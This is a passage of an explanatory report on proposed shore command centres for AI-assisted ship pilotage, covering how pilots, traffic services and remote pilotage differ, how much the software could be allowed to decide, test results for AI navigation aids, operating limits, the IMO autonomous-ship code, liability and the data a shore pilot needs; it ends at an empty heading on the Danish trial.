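# Shore Command Centres for AI-Assisted Ship Pilotage: Human Oversight, Staffing and the Number of Pilots Needed

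## Pilots, traffic services and shore centres today

In maritime pilotage, a licensed mariner with detailed local knowledge, the pilot, directs a ship's navigation through a particular stretch of water, such as a harbour, river or canal. Coastal states make pilotage compulsory for certain ships in certain areas. The pilot normally works on the ship's bridge and boards by climbing a ladder from a small boat. *Mapping safe maritime pilotage* (Preston, 2026) quotes Matthew Williams of the International Maritime Pilots' Association (IMPA), who says a pilot boards a ship every ten seconds worldwide.

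A shore command centre for AI-assisted pilotage would move part of this work into a control room on land. Licensed pilots there would supervise software that detects hazards, predicts how ships will move and recommends manoeuvres, and one pilot might oversee more than one ship. No centre that does all of this seems to exist. Several existing services each do part of it, and people often confuse them. They are easier to understand with some knowledge of the pilot's ordinary job, which any centre would have to reproduce.

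### One transit, from ladder to berth

Suppose a bulk carrier, 200 metres long and 32 metres wide, is inbound for a river port. Its master (captain) sends ahead the ship's expected arrival time, dimensions and draught (the depth of hull below the waterline). The master also drafts a plan for the whole passage to the berth, as *International Best Practices for Maritime Pilotage* recommends. The plan is provisional because some details have to wait for the pilot. Meanwhile, the pilot looks up the ship's characteristics, the forecasts and any notices about temporary hazards. Clear Seas' *Technology Implications for Marine Pilotage* (2024) describes this planning as a distinct part of every assignment in Canada, before the passage itself and the reporting afterwards.

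When a pilot reaches the bridge, the pilot and the master first exchange information. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets the standard for this exchange in its 2004 resolution *Recommendations on training and certification and on operational procedures for maritime pilots*. The master hands over a pilot card with the ship's basic data and also provides its stopping distances, its turning circles and any faults in the machinery or navigation equipment. The pilot explains the route, the expected currents and traffic, the tugs and the berth. They agree on a plan, a fallback and the language they will use. IMO recommends a boarding point far enough out to leave time and sea room for this exchange, which should continue until the pilotage ends. A poor exchange can lead to an accident. The bulk carrier Pacific Century struck a wharf on departure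 after its master and pilot failed to agree clearly on the procedure, according to The Maritime Executive's *Master and Pilot at Fault as Bulker Contacted Wharf During Departure*.

Then the pilot starts giving orders for course, rudder and engine. The helmsman repeats each order and carries it out, and the pilot checks the rudder indicator and the swing of the bow to confirm that the ship is responding correctly. Bridge equipment and its layout vary from ship to ship, which Preston lists among the difficulties of the job. Many pilots therefore carry a portable pilot unit, a tablet with its own precise positioning that still works if the ship's instruments are wrong.

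Much of a pilot's skill is in judging how the water will affect the ship. If the bulk carrier moves through the water at 8 knots while a 1-knot current runs straight across the channel, the pilot has to point the bow into the current by about 7 degrees, the angle whose sine is 1/8, to stay on the planned line. At 4 knots the sine is 1/4 and the angle is more than 14 degrees. A ship travelling at an angle to its track also takes up more of the channel. The width it needs is its length times the sine of that angle, plus its width times the cosine, which for this ship is about 57 metres at 8 knots and 81 metres at 4. Slowing down, the natural reaction to a tight place, therefore makes the ship effectively wider. But a faster ship sinks deeper in shallow water, an effect known as squat, and near a bank the flow tends to draw its stern in. Its wake is also larger and may damage moored boats. The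 pilot therefore keeps adjusting the speed, and has to do so early because a loaded bulk carrier responds slowly.

Two large ships that pass close together disturb each other's steering, so the pilot calls the oncoming ship by radio and arranges to meet it on a straight reach rather than in the bend. For IMPA's *R-Pilot Phase 2 Report* (2025), part of an international study of whether pilots could work from ashore, experienced pilots set out every step they take. Their list includes position against the planned track, safe speed, meeting and overtaking, wake, clearance under the keel, the pull of passing ships, bank effects, and drift from wind and tide. For most of these, the pilot has to "perceive, comprehend and act", perceiving partly through instruments and partly through the bridge windows.

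As the ship slows near the berth, its rudder becomes less effective and tugs take over much of the manoeuvring. The pilot tells each tug by radio where to push or pull and how hard, watches the speed of the bow and the stern separately, and coordinates with the mooring crew on the quay. If the bridge officers do not understand the language used, IMO asks the pilot to explain what was said as soon as practicable, so that they can check what the tugs do next. Once the ship is moored, the pilot leaves and reports anything that other pilots or the authorities should know.

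### What the pilot decides and what stays with the master

During the transit the pilot decides the ship's course and speed, where to meet other ships, when to begin a turn and how to use the tugs. Countries define this power differently in law. According to Clear Seas, Canadian law gives the pilot "conduct" of the ship while the master keeps command. The master may take conduct back only with reasonable grounds to believe that the pilot is endangering the ship, and must then report to the Minister of Transport within three days. Dutch regulators describe the pilot as advising the master, which sounds like a weaker role.

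Under either wording, the master remains responsible for the ship's safety. IMO states that a pilot's presence on board does not relieve the master or the officer of the watch of their duties, and it requires the bridge officers to support the pilot and monitor the pilot's actions at all times. A master who watches a pilot run the ship aground without objecting has also failed in their duty. The pilot may refuse to take a ship that endangers navigation or the environment, but must report the refusal and the reason immediately.

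Pilots also carry personal legal risk. In November 2026 a pilot faced an indictment for manslaughter over a fatal 2024 collision in the Houston Ship Channel, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pilot Guiding Bulker Indicted on Manslaughter Charge for 2024 Fatality*. An indictment is an accusation and does not establish guilt. Anyone who takes a job in a shore centre will want to know whether they would face the same legal risk, and whether it would extend to decisions that software proposed.

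### Services that are easily confused

A vessel traffic service (VTS) is a government-authorised shore service that monitors the traffic in an area and informs, warns or organises ships. In Rotterdam, according to World Port Development, the harbour master divides the port into 11 sectors, each with its own operator, who tells ships about traffic, weather and water levels and gives instructions where necessary. The international guideline for VTS, IALA's *Provision of a VTS* (2021), adds the task of responding to developing unsafe situations. If a ship is unsure of its position or strays from its route, the operator may give it the distance and bearing to the edge of the channel, or advise a change of course. This help can be confused with pilotage because over the radio it sounds a lot like a pilot's advice.

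Advice from a vessel traffic service (VTS) is legally distinct from pilotage. Governments establish traffic services under a regulation of the international safety convention, SOLAS, while pilotage rests on separate national laws and on a licence for one area. Where pilotage is compulsory, someone who holds that licence must direct the ship's navigation. VTS operators qualify under a different scheme and have different obligations, so their advice, however good, does not count as pilotage. IALA advises that operators should not use bridge commands such as "Hard to Starboard", and that their support should aim to get the ship to a place of safety, where it can resolve its problem or take a pilot on board.

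The traffic operator has authority over the traffic, while the pilot has a say in how one ship moves. A master must comply with a VTS instruction unless safety or the protection of the environment demands otherwise, but a Dutch master may depart from a shore pilot's advice and only has to report it. The operator and the pilot also work together. In British ports a pilot on the bridge can ask the VTS for navigational support, and some ports have a rehearsed procedure in which the operator counts a ship down to its turn, as *MGN 401 (M+F) Amendment 3 Navigation* (2022) describes.

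IMO was already concerned about blurring these roles in 1985, when it warned that traffic services should not "disturb the traditional relationship between master and pilot". The same text used the term "navigational assistance service" for a service to vessels, and IMO's *Guidelines for Vessel Traffic Services* (1997) listed it among the services that a VTS may offer in addition to basic information. IMO replaced the 1997 guidelines in 2021, but much of the literature, including the R-Pilot report, still uses the term.

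Rotterdam also has actual pilotage from the shore. When the sea is too rough for a pilot to board, a licensed pilot ashore can guide ships by VHF, the short-range marine radio, in either direction between the pilot station at sea and just inside the river mouth. Port of Rotterdam's *Beleidsregel loodsen op afstand Rotterdam 2025* (2024) is the current rule, under which the harbour master opens the service to ships of up to 160 metres with a draught of up to 10 metres. The maximum length for loaded tankers is 125 metres. The service is available only if a helicopter cannot deliver the pilot and communication with the ship is adequate. The 200-metre bulk carrier is too long to qualify and would have to wait outside.

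The harbour master says the previous draught limit of 14.3 metres for inbound ships proved too high, because deeper ships need more room to manoeuvre than radio advice can safely allow for. The explanatory note also records no incidents with small loaded tankers under this service since 2015. This is encouraging, but the note does not give the number of passages, and the port chose these ships because they handle well. The harbour master still calls piloting from ashore less than optimal.

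Under shore-based pilotage, the master must acknowledge all advice immediately and repeat back every course and speed, according to the Dutch sailing directions (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, *Block for HP1 to NL Ntm 68c/21*, 2021). The following page (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, *Block for HP1 to NL Ntm 68d/21*, 2021) also requires the master to report any deviation from the advice, and confirms that a master who accepts shore-based pilotage has met the legal requirement to take a pilot.

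Remote pilotage goes further, because no pilot boards at any stage. IMPA define it as a licensed pilot ashore directing a ship's navigation as a "mutually exclusive alternative" to a pilot on the bridge. They use this definition to distinguish it from Rotterdam's service, where a pilot normally boards once the ship reaches sheltered water and takes it through the port. IMPA represent pilots, who have a stake in this distinction, and it is less sharp than the definition suggests. For the few miles off Rotterdam, a ship's only pilot is ashore, and Dutch law counts that as pilotage. The differences are that the distance is short, the ships are modest in size and bad weather justifies the practice.

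Remote navigation is another distinct activity, in which operators in a remote operations centre (ROC) plan, carry out and monitor the voyage of an automated or remotely operated ship in place of the bridge team. These operators are commonly called "pilots", but the ship may still need a licensed pilot with local knowledge when it enters compulsory pilotage waters. That pilot would direct the operators much as a pilot today directs the officers on a bridge.

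| Service | Who provides it | What the ship gets | Is it pilotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTS | Traffic operator under government authority | Information, warnings, advice and traffic instructions | No |
| Shore-based pilotage, as in Rotterdam | Licensed pilot ashore | Courses and speeds by radio on the approach, when boarding is impossible | Yes, for that stretch |
| Remote pilotage | Licensed pilot ashore | Direction of the whole transit, in place of a pilot on the bridge | Yes, where national law permits it |
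| Remote navigation | Operator in an ROC | Control of the voyage itself | No |

### Why move pilots ashore

The most serious argument for piloting from shore is the danger of the boarding ladder. A pilot steps from a moving boat onto a rope ladder on the side of a moving ship, often at night, and relies on a crew of strangers to have rigged it properly. For its yearly safety campaign, in which more than 740 pilots took part, IMPA (2026) collected 4,051 reports from 34 countries and found that 13% of the boarding arrangements broke the rules. *Safety Campaign Results 2023* (IMPA, 2023) reported a rate above 16%, with ladders as the main cause. These figures count equipment faults reported by the pilots who use it, so they show that the hazard is widespread but not how often someone falls.

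They also point to a cheaper remedy, rigging the ladders correctly. *Shipping Industry Guidance on Pilot Transfer Arrangements* (2022) still describes the ladder as the safest and most efficient way to board at sea. Helicopters and specially stable boats are other options, and the Dutch already use both. The danger of boarding is a strong reason to change how pilots board, but it justifies keeping them ashore only if directing the ship from there is about as safe for the ship, because a tanker grounding can hurt far more people than a ladder accident.

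Another complaint is that ships have to wait for pilots. On 5 December 2024, waves of about 2.4 metres led the Port of Rotterdam to change its pilot service for ships under 125 metres (*Amended Pilot Service for small vessels*, 2024). Shore-based pilotage already relieves some of this disruption, but there seems to be no official figure for how many ship-hours a full centre would save, or how much travel time it would save pilots. The travel saving would be large where the pilot station lies far offshore and small where the boat trip takes a few minutes.

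Pilotage authorities in several countries are worried about recruitment. Clear Seas expects that the pool of experienced mariners from which pilots traditionally come will shrink as mariners age and nobody replaces them. It also notes that climbing a ladder on a heaving ship "is not for everyone". Its executive director's message does not estimate the shortfall. A shore post would open the job to people who can no longer make the climb, or never could, and might keep older pilots at work longer. It would do less about the shortage of sea experience, because a shore pilot needs the same knowledge of ships and local water, and a centre might even draw experienced people away from the boats.

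The case for remote pilotage is weakest on cost. A shore centre could save on boats, crews, helicopters and travel, but it would still need some of the boats, and it would add data links, sensors, software, a control room and support staff. No official or scholarly estimate of the net effect seems to exist. Some people hope for a larger saving from having one pilot handle several ships, but remote pilotage would not necessarily bring this. In its specification, IMPA asks for a system that lets many ships proceed at once under "their assigned maritime pilots", which seems to mean the present ratio of pilots to ships. Any reduction in the number of pilots per ship would have to come from the software.

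### The command centre as a proposal

A command centre here means one that would combine the traffic picture of a VTS, the licensed pilot of remote pilotage, the workstations and data links of an ROC, and AI navigation aids. During the bulk carrier's transit, software would track the other ships, estimate the current, work out the angle to steer and propose a speed. A shore pilot would check the proposal against local knowledge and stay in touch with the master, whose bridge team would still steer the ship.

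Such a centre needs at least four posts, including a shore pilot, a watch supervisor and technical support. The shore pilot supervises the transits and speaks to the ships. The watch supervisor assigns ships to pilots, monitors the workload and closes the service when conditions get too bad. In Rotterdam, a traffic duty officer and the head of the pilot watch play a similar role, coordinating shore-based pilotage and assessing the conditions together. Technical support maintains the links, sensors and software, and warns the pilot when a data source becomes unreliable, ideally before the pilot has acted on it.

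The last post is a boarding pilot on call for ships that fall outside the centre's limits or develop a problem during the passage. But when weather prevents pilots from boarding by ladder at sea, the pilot on call cannot board there either. Rotterdam deals with this by keeping the remote stretch short and putting a pilot on board in sheltered water. A centre covering a whole river would need another solution, such as a safe anchorage along the way.

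The phrase "command centre" can mislead, as Singapore's system shows. In August 2026 the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (MPA, 2026) announced that its Integrated Port Operations Command, Control and Communications system was in operation. The system combines live data from many sources on a map, which the authority's officers use to coordinate operations, share information, spot risks and send resources where they are needed. Designers of a pilotage centre would want a similar display, but MPA described a tool for managing a port and its incidents, and did not mention pilots directing ships through it or AI recommending manoeuvres. At the same event MPA announced a separate agreement with the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote operations in the port's waters.

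The complete arrangement is still only a proposal. In 2025 IMPA assessed two candidate systems for remote pilotage and found neither mature enough even to test in compulsory pilotage waters, although the assessment did not require either system to let a pilot supervise AI. Evidence about the complete arrangement has to come from four existing practices, each of which resembles part of it. In trials of remote pilotage, most importantly the Danish trial at the entrance to the Baltic, pilots direct real ships from shore, though in waters where pilotage is only recommended. Vessel traffic services have decades of experience monitoring many ships at once, but their staff are not responsible for steering them. In remote operations centres for automated ships, operators supervise machines and take over from them, but most of these operators are not pilots. AI navigation aids on the bridge show what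 the software can detect and recommend when a crew is there to look out of the window.

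## Deciding what the AI may do and who is in charge

The software in a command centre could do anything from improving the pilot's map to steering the ship. What it is allowed to do affects the shore pilot's workload, the number of pilots the centre needs and who is responsible for an accident, so a designer has to decide this early.

Suppose a container ship 220 metres long is heading upriver at 10 knots, with its master and bridge team on board and its pilot ashore. A tanker is coming down at 10 knots, 3 nautical miles away along the channel. They will meet in nine minutes in the middle of a bend, where both ships need extra room to turn. If the container ship slows to 6 knots at once, they will meet on the straight reach below, nearly 700 metres short of the middle of the bend. Large ships lose speed gradually, and if this one takes three minutes to slow down, that distance falls to just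 under 600 metres. Each minute of delay in deciding shortens it by almost 80 metres more.

Four arrangements, in order of increasing delegation, would handle this meeting differently.

| Arrangement | Who should notice the tanker | Who decides to slow down | Who can stop the manoeuvre | If the shore pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only: the AI informs the shore pilot, who advises the ship | Software, shore pilot, bridge team | Shore pilot, unless the master objects | Shore pilot or master | The ship gets no advice and carries on as last agreed |
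| Approval mode: the AI proposes and the shore pilot accepts or rejects each instruction | Software, shore pilot, bridge team | Shore pilot, unless the master objects | Shore pilot or master | The proposal never reaches the ship |
| Direct advice: the AI advises the bridge and the shore pilot supervises by exception | Software and bridge team; the shore pilot if watching this ship | Master, on the software's advice | Master, or shore pilot by radio | The advice stands |
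| Delegated steering: the AI steers within limits and calls for help | Software, with the bridge team as backup | Software | Master, or shore pilot through an override or the master | The ship carries on, or enters a preset safe state if the software has called for help |

If the software may only provide information, it draws the ships' predicted tracks and marks where they will meet. The shore pilot sees that they will meet in the bend and tells the master by radio to slow down. Rotterdam's shore-based pilotage already works much like this, without the AI. If the software misses the tanker, the pilot may still hear of it from the VTS or the tanker's own pilot.

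In approval mode the software works out the new speed, and the pilot has to accept it before it goes to the bridge. If the pilot does not respond, the instruction is not sent. This can be dangerous, because if nobody tells the container ship to slow down, it will meet the tanker in the bend. Proposals also become out of date while the pilot thinks, as the two ships come about 310 metres closer in 30 seconds. Each proposal therefore needs an expiry time, and the centre has to decide what happens when it expires, for example an alarm to the watch supervisor.

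When the AI advises the master directly, the pilot's silence lets the advice through instead of blocking it. The master can still refuse the advice, so a person still decides whether the ship follows it. However, a master who has never seen the river is poorly placed to judge local advice. The master may also get conflicting advice, for example by reading "6 knots" on a screen and then hearing the shore pilot say "keep your speed". The centre needs a rule that the pilot's spoken advice prevails, and the screen should withdraw its advice as soon as the pilot speaks.

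Letting software steer means deciding what the ship should do if the software reaches its limits and nobody answers its call for help. A small ferry can stop and hold its position, but a loaded tanker travelling with the current cannot, and even the container ship, heading into the current, would struggle to do so in a bend. The software therefore has to call for help on the straight before the bend, early enough for the ship to stop there if no one responds.

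Under information only and approval mode, the shore pilot must act on every instruction, which limits how many ships one pilot can handle. Any large reduction in the number of pilots would have to come from direct advice or delegated steering, where the AI can proceed without waiting for the pilot. A centre could also change arrangements during a transit, using approval mode on an open reach and information only in a difficult bend. That seems a sensible way to start, provided everyone always knows which arrangement applies.

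### How AI navigation aids work

An AI navigation aid usually combines data from radar, the Automatic Identification System (AIS) and cameras. Radar measures the distance and direction of anything that reflects its signal, but it does not identify the object. Ships with AIS broadcast their name, position, course and speed by radio, but many small boats do not carry it and some broadcasts are wrong. Cameras can recognise a rowing boat or a drifting log, although less well in fog and darkness. The software matches the detections that seem to belong to the same object and follows each object over time.

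It then predicts how close each object will come. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes after a time t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², at a distance of |**r** + **v**t|. This formula assumes that both ships hold their course and speed, which is reasonable at sea but misleading in a river. Suppose the river in the example turns through 60 degrees. With both ships at 10 knots, the formula predicts a collision in nine minutes, because it extends both tracks in straight lines to the same point. If the container ship is doing 6 knots, the formula predicts that the ships will miss each other by about 690 metres. In fact the tanker will follow the bend and pass the container ship on the straight, perhaps 100 metres away. The second prediction is more dangerous because it makes a close pass look safe. An aid for river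 pilotage therefore has to predict movement along the channel.

Finally, the software may recommend a manoeuvre. In one common method, it simulates a fixed set of courses and speeds and scores each on collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and the effort of the manoeuvre. It then recommends the option with the best overall score. The designers have to choose how much each part counts, and that choice affects safety. If they give too much weight to effort, for instance, the software will recommend slowing down later than it should.

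### What tests have found so far

There is little public evidence of how well commercial aids perform. *AI Pilot-Assist Technology Has Arrived on the Mississippi River* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that the developer Mythos AI installed a system on a working Mississippi towboat in August 2025. The system looks for floating logs, nearby vessels and buoys that have moved out of place, estimates the stopping distance in the current conditions and recommends throttle settings to the "pilot", who here is the person steering the towboat. The towboat company's chief operating officer said the system "shows real promise". Neither the company nor the developer gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and a command centre would need both.

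Orca AI, another developer, has a much larger installation. Torsten Pedersen, who oversaw its introduction at the shipping company Seaspan, took it from small trials to 100 ships, according to the customer's side. In The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, published in September 2026, Pedersen's team reports immediate safety improvements from analysing arrivals and departures afterwards and giving captains feedback. That is useful, but it is little evidence of whether live advice prevents accidents. The article also mentions test data suggesting a lower risk of collision, but gives no numbers.

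*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed recent test. It examined whether vision-language models, AI models that interpret pictures as well as text, could recognise hazards that ordinary collision avoidance misses and choose a safe response. For example, a diver's flag on a buoy means that there may be people under the water, but software that only measures distances cannot recognise that warning.

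The researchers used 40 harbour scenes photographed from a small research ferry in Norway, ten for each of four hazards. The diver's flags and the people in the water were real, but an image model added the fires and warning signs to the photographs. The researchers' software marked each picture with up to 15 short, straight paths over clear water, and each model being tested had to choose one or hold position. At least 11 people judged which choices were acceptable and which were best. The researchers asked each model three times and took the majority answer.

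| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning setting | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always turn to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |

The best model scored higher than the simple rules, but 40 scenes are too few to firmly establish that it is better. Its score of 68% has a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 80%, which overlaps with the 35% to 65% interval for always turning to starboard. The models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path. Another AI model graded their understanding of the hazard on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest score was 0.87, from a model that took about a minute, while a faster one scored 0.83 in under six seconds. Small, unfamiliar hazards caused most of the failures. Nearly 64% of the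 answers about diver's flags fell in the worst-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with about 1% of those about fires.

In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the chosen path took the ferry an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute at 1 knot. Christensen and colleagues also made five live runs past a diver's flag. A person raised the alert, the model chose a path in about 30 seconds, and an operator ashore then took over. The runs show that this sequence works on a real boat, but they did not test whether the system would have noticed the flag without help.

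Even if a model answered in six seconds, the container ship and the tanker would be about 60 metres closer by then. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, so the scores are a poor guide to the limits of the technology. Holding position, the ferry's safe default, is harder for a large ship. A centre could use such a model now as an extra lookout that provides information only, because a wrong answer would just make the pilot glance at the camera, whereas with delegated steering the same mistake could move the ship.

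### Writing the operating limits

An AI function's operating limits are the conditions it was designed and approved for. Software needs a more detailed list of these conditions than Rotterdam's rules give for its human service, and each entry should include a measurement and a consequence. An entry for direct advice in the example bend might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Condition | Limit | How the centre knows | If the ship is outside the limit |
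|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Average up to 12 m/s, gusts up to 15 m/s | Wind gauge at the bend | The shore pilot gives all instructions |
| Visibility | At least 2 nautical miles | Sensors on both banks | The shore pilot gives all instructions |
| Traffic | One oncoming ship over 100 metres long, and no meeting in the bend | Radar and AIS | The ship waits on the straight reach |
| Ship size | Length up to 230 metres, draught up to 10 metres | Pilot card, confirmed by the master | A boarding pilot takes the ship |
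| Data link | Delay under 1 second, no gap over 5 seconds | Automatic link monitor | The master follows the agreed fallback plan |

At the visibility limit, the cameras can see a ship closing at 20 knots six minutes before it would reach them. If cameras have to confirm what radar detects, a half-mile limit would leave only 90 seconds.

Separate limits for each condition can miss dangerous combinations. An 11 m/s wind may be harmless to a lightly loaded container ship moving at 10 knots, but could push it across the channel at 6 knots. The ship also has to stay within the limits until it reaches the next place where it can safely stop. If only present conditions are checked, the pilot could have to take over halfway round a bend. A person still has to look out for hazards the designers did not foresee, such as a diver's flag, which would not breach any of the five limits in the table.

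The IMO's new code for autonomous ships, in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), uses a similar scheme at two levels. Each autonomous function has its own limits, called an operational design domain, and the system should detect whether it is inside them. The whole ship has a wider operational envelope. If one function fails but the ship can still operate safely, the ship is in a degraded state. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have planned. The code suggests setting limits for conditions such as wind, visibility, water depth, current, connectivity and the number of ships within six nautical miles. It leaves the values to the applicant and the flag state, the country where the ship is registered.

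### What the IMO code requires

IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July, but governments do not have to apply it. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version is due to be adopted by July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship certification company DNV, describes 2032 as the earliest date and adds that IMO's Maritime Safety Committee may have to revisit it.

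The code covers cargo ships, normally those of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). It can apply to a single autonomous or remotely operated function on a ship with a full crew, so it would clearly cover delegated steering. It probably would not cover information only, approval mode or direct advice, because the crew still navigates and better automation alone does not make a ship autonomous. However, the code's preamble refers to technology "augmenting or replacing" what the crew does, so a flag state could argue that the code covers direct advice because it augments the bridge team's work.

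Every ship under the code must have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation in every mode and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre only if nobody is on board. The container ship in the example has a crew, so its master would have to stay on the ship. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time.

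A remote operator is a qualified person who operates some or all of a ship's functions from a remote centre. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that international rules set for seafarers, plus training in remote operation. They may keep a navigational watch from shore. They must understand what the system is doing, check its decisions where appropriate and override it if necessary. The code also expects them to be "always" able and prepared to take over without endangering the task. It is doubtful whether a person supervising several ships could do this in time. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Only one location may have control at any time.

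None of this gives a shore pilot a role. IMO lists pilots among the "third parties", who deal with an autonomous ship but don't take part in operating it. That fits a pilot who advises by radio. A shore pilot with an override button would be operating one of the ship's functions, and would therefore meet the definition of a remote operator. The centre would then probably need certification as a remote operations centre. The code has no rule for someone who is both a pilot and a remote operator. A cautious designer would have the shore pilot give orders to the master or the remote operator and leave the controls to them.

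### Guiding from ashore under Danish and Finnish law

Whether the shore pilot's work counts as pilotage depends on national law. Denmark's Pilotage Act defines shore-based pilotage as pilotage "by communication from land" and a pilot as a person whom the maritime authority has certified, so software cannot be a pilot there. In approval mode, the instruction is arguably still the certified pilot's own, because the pilot has accepted it. This is much less clear with direct advice, because the pilot may never have looked at the instruction that the bridge crew followed.

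A separate order, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om forsøg med landbaseret lodsning*, governs trials. A trial without a pilot on board needs permission from the Danish Maritime Authority and must be safe enough for the ship, other ships and the marine environment. However, Marine Link's *Denmark Launches Data-Driven Remote Pilotage* (2025) reports that the Danish Emergency Management Agency approved the current trial by the state pilotage company DanPilot, so a new applicant should check which body now decides. The legal article *Digital pilotage and the need for its appraisal* argues that remote pilotage is still pilotage by nature, but that it is uncertain whether existing law can accommodate it. Permission for a trial does not settle whether the law can accommodate a permanent service.

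Finland wrote remote pilotage into its law earlier. A former act passed by Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament, let pilotage companies apply to the transport agency Traficom for a renewable permit of up to five years. The Pilotage Act of 2023 has since replaced that act and was still in force when Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki luotsauslain 70 §:n muuttamisesta* (2025) changed its rules on penalty payments from January 2026. A company applying today must meet the conditions of the 2023 act instead.

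### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The article probably does not apply to most pilotage tools, although its requirements seem to suit a command centre.

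An AI system can count as high-risk under the act in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III. The list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not shipping, pilotage or vessel traffic services. The second is to be a safety component of a product that needs independent approval under certain EU laws. The marine equipment directive is one of those laws, but most of the act's duties, including Article 14, do not apply directly to equipment it covers. Instead, the European Commission must take the act's requirements into account when it writes new technical standards for marine equipment. Article 14 could therefore influence approved bridge equipment in the future without binding its makers directly.

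A centre could easily overlook that Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, or allocates tasks according to their individual behaviour or traits. Software that tracked each pilot's alertness and assigned ships accordingly could well be high-risk, even if the software guiding the ships was not. The duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, so a centre planning to use such software should check which date now applies.

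### Who is liable for bad advice

Suppose the software proposes 6 knots without allowing for a strong crosswind. The shore pilot accepts the proposal, the master follows it, and the container ship drifts into the tanker. The tanker's owner would normally claim first against the container ship's owner. The 1910 Collision Convention, which many maritime countries apply, keeps the owner liable for a collision caused by a pilot's fault, even if the ship was obliged to take the pilot. It does not distinguish between pilots on board and ashore, so it probably covers both. The master could share the blame for failing to notice the drift.

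The shore pilot's legal position depends on national law, which often limits a pilot's financial liability but does not necessarily protect against losing a licence or being prosecuted. A pilot who accepts the AI's proposal makes it their own advice, and arguing that the software was usually right may be a weak defence. A pilot who had 20 seconds to decide and could not see the wind data has a better defence, because those conditions suggest that some responsibility lies with the organisation that designed the workstation and set the workload. If that defence fails, approval mode can leave the pilot alone responsible for a decision they had little chance to check.

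The pilotage organisation might be able to recover its losses from the software supplier, depending largely on their contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured sailor could use it to claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence. It would not help the owners of the two ships, because it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes.

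Liability is less settled when the shore pilot supervises by exception. If the pilot never looked at the advice, a court would have to decide whether they should have, which might depend on how many other ships they were watching. No court seems to have ruled on this. The MASS Code makes the master responsible for the ship's operation but does not settle who pays for the damage. gCaptain, a shipping news site, lists the duties of remote operators and liability for autonomous decisions among the issues that IMO's review of its rules left unresolved.

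Whatever the arrangement, the parties will need to establish what the software displayed and how the pilot responded. The MASS Code requires ships to keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. A centre whose software only gives advice probably falls outside that rule but should adopt it anyway. It should also record how long each proposal was on the screen before the pilot accepted it, since that may be the best evidence of whether the pilot had a real chance to refuse.

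## Giving a pilot ashore the information and voice contact to guide a ship

Shore pilots need enough information to recognise a bad proposal before they can refuse it. On the bridge, a pilot picks up much of this information without asking, such as the bow starting to swing, a shudder as the water gets shallow, or a helmsman hesitating before repeating an order. A pilot in a control room has only the information that someone has chosen to measure and send.

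For the R-Pilot study, pilots listed 31 kinds of information they use, and IMPA published the list with a weight and a maximum delay for each. Fifteen have the highest weight, and 13 of those should arrive within 200 milliseconds. The table arranges the main ones by the stage at which the pilot of the 220-metre container ship in the earlier example would need them.

| Stage | What the shore pilot must see or hear | Longest acceptable delay | What can go wrong without it |
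|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange with the master | Faults and handling data; the master's tone, command of the language and apparent competence | 200 milliseconds for speech | The pilot plans for a ship that steers better, or a crew that understands more, than this one |
| Straight reach | Position, heading and speed; depth and wind | 200 milliseconds; 5 seconds for depth and wind | The ship drifts towards the bank before the pilot corrects it |
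| Bend | Rate of turn, rudder angle and the view from the bridge; engine speed | 200 milliseconds; 5 seconds for engine speed | The pilot notices too late that the helmsman has turned the wheel the wrong way |
| Meeting the tanker | Radar that the pilot can adjust and the view ahead; AIS | 200 milliseconds; 5 seconds for AIS | The pilot misses a small boat without AIS, or misjudges the passing distance |
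| Berth | Precise position, thrusters, and radio contact with tugs and the mooring crew | 200 milliseconds | A tug pushes at the wrong moment and the ship hits the quay |

The list has no separate entry for the current. A pilot can work out the current by comparing the ship's heading and speed through the water with its movement over the ground, but only if the readings come from the same moment.

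At 10 knots the container ship moves 1 metre in 200 milliseconds, 26 metres in 5 seconds and 77 metres in 15 seconds. If it is turning at 20 degrees a minute, its heading also changes by 5 degrees in those 15 seconds. A pilot who corrects the turn using a 15-second-old picture is therefore responding to an out-of-date position and heading.

The 200-millisecond limit comes from the pilots' judgement, and it looks strict for some instrument readings. A large ship's rudder can take almost half a minute to swing from one side to the other, so a one-second delay in showing its angle should matter little. The limit makes more sense for speech, because people start talking over each other when the line is slow. It also rules out geostationary satellites, because a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to one and back down. Mobile networks and low-orbit satellites can meet the limit.

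The weights also need some caution and are more useful as a ranking. According to IMPA, pilotage without any of the 15 top items "would result in a maritime safety incident", but pilots brought ships in for centuries without two of them, satellite positioning and AIS.

### The Danish trial

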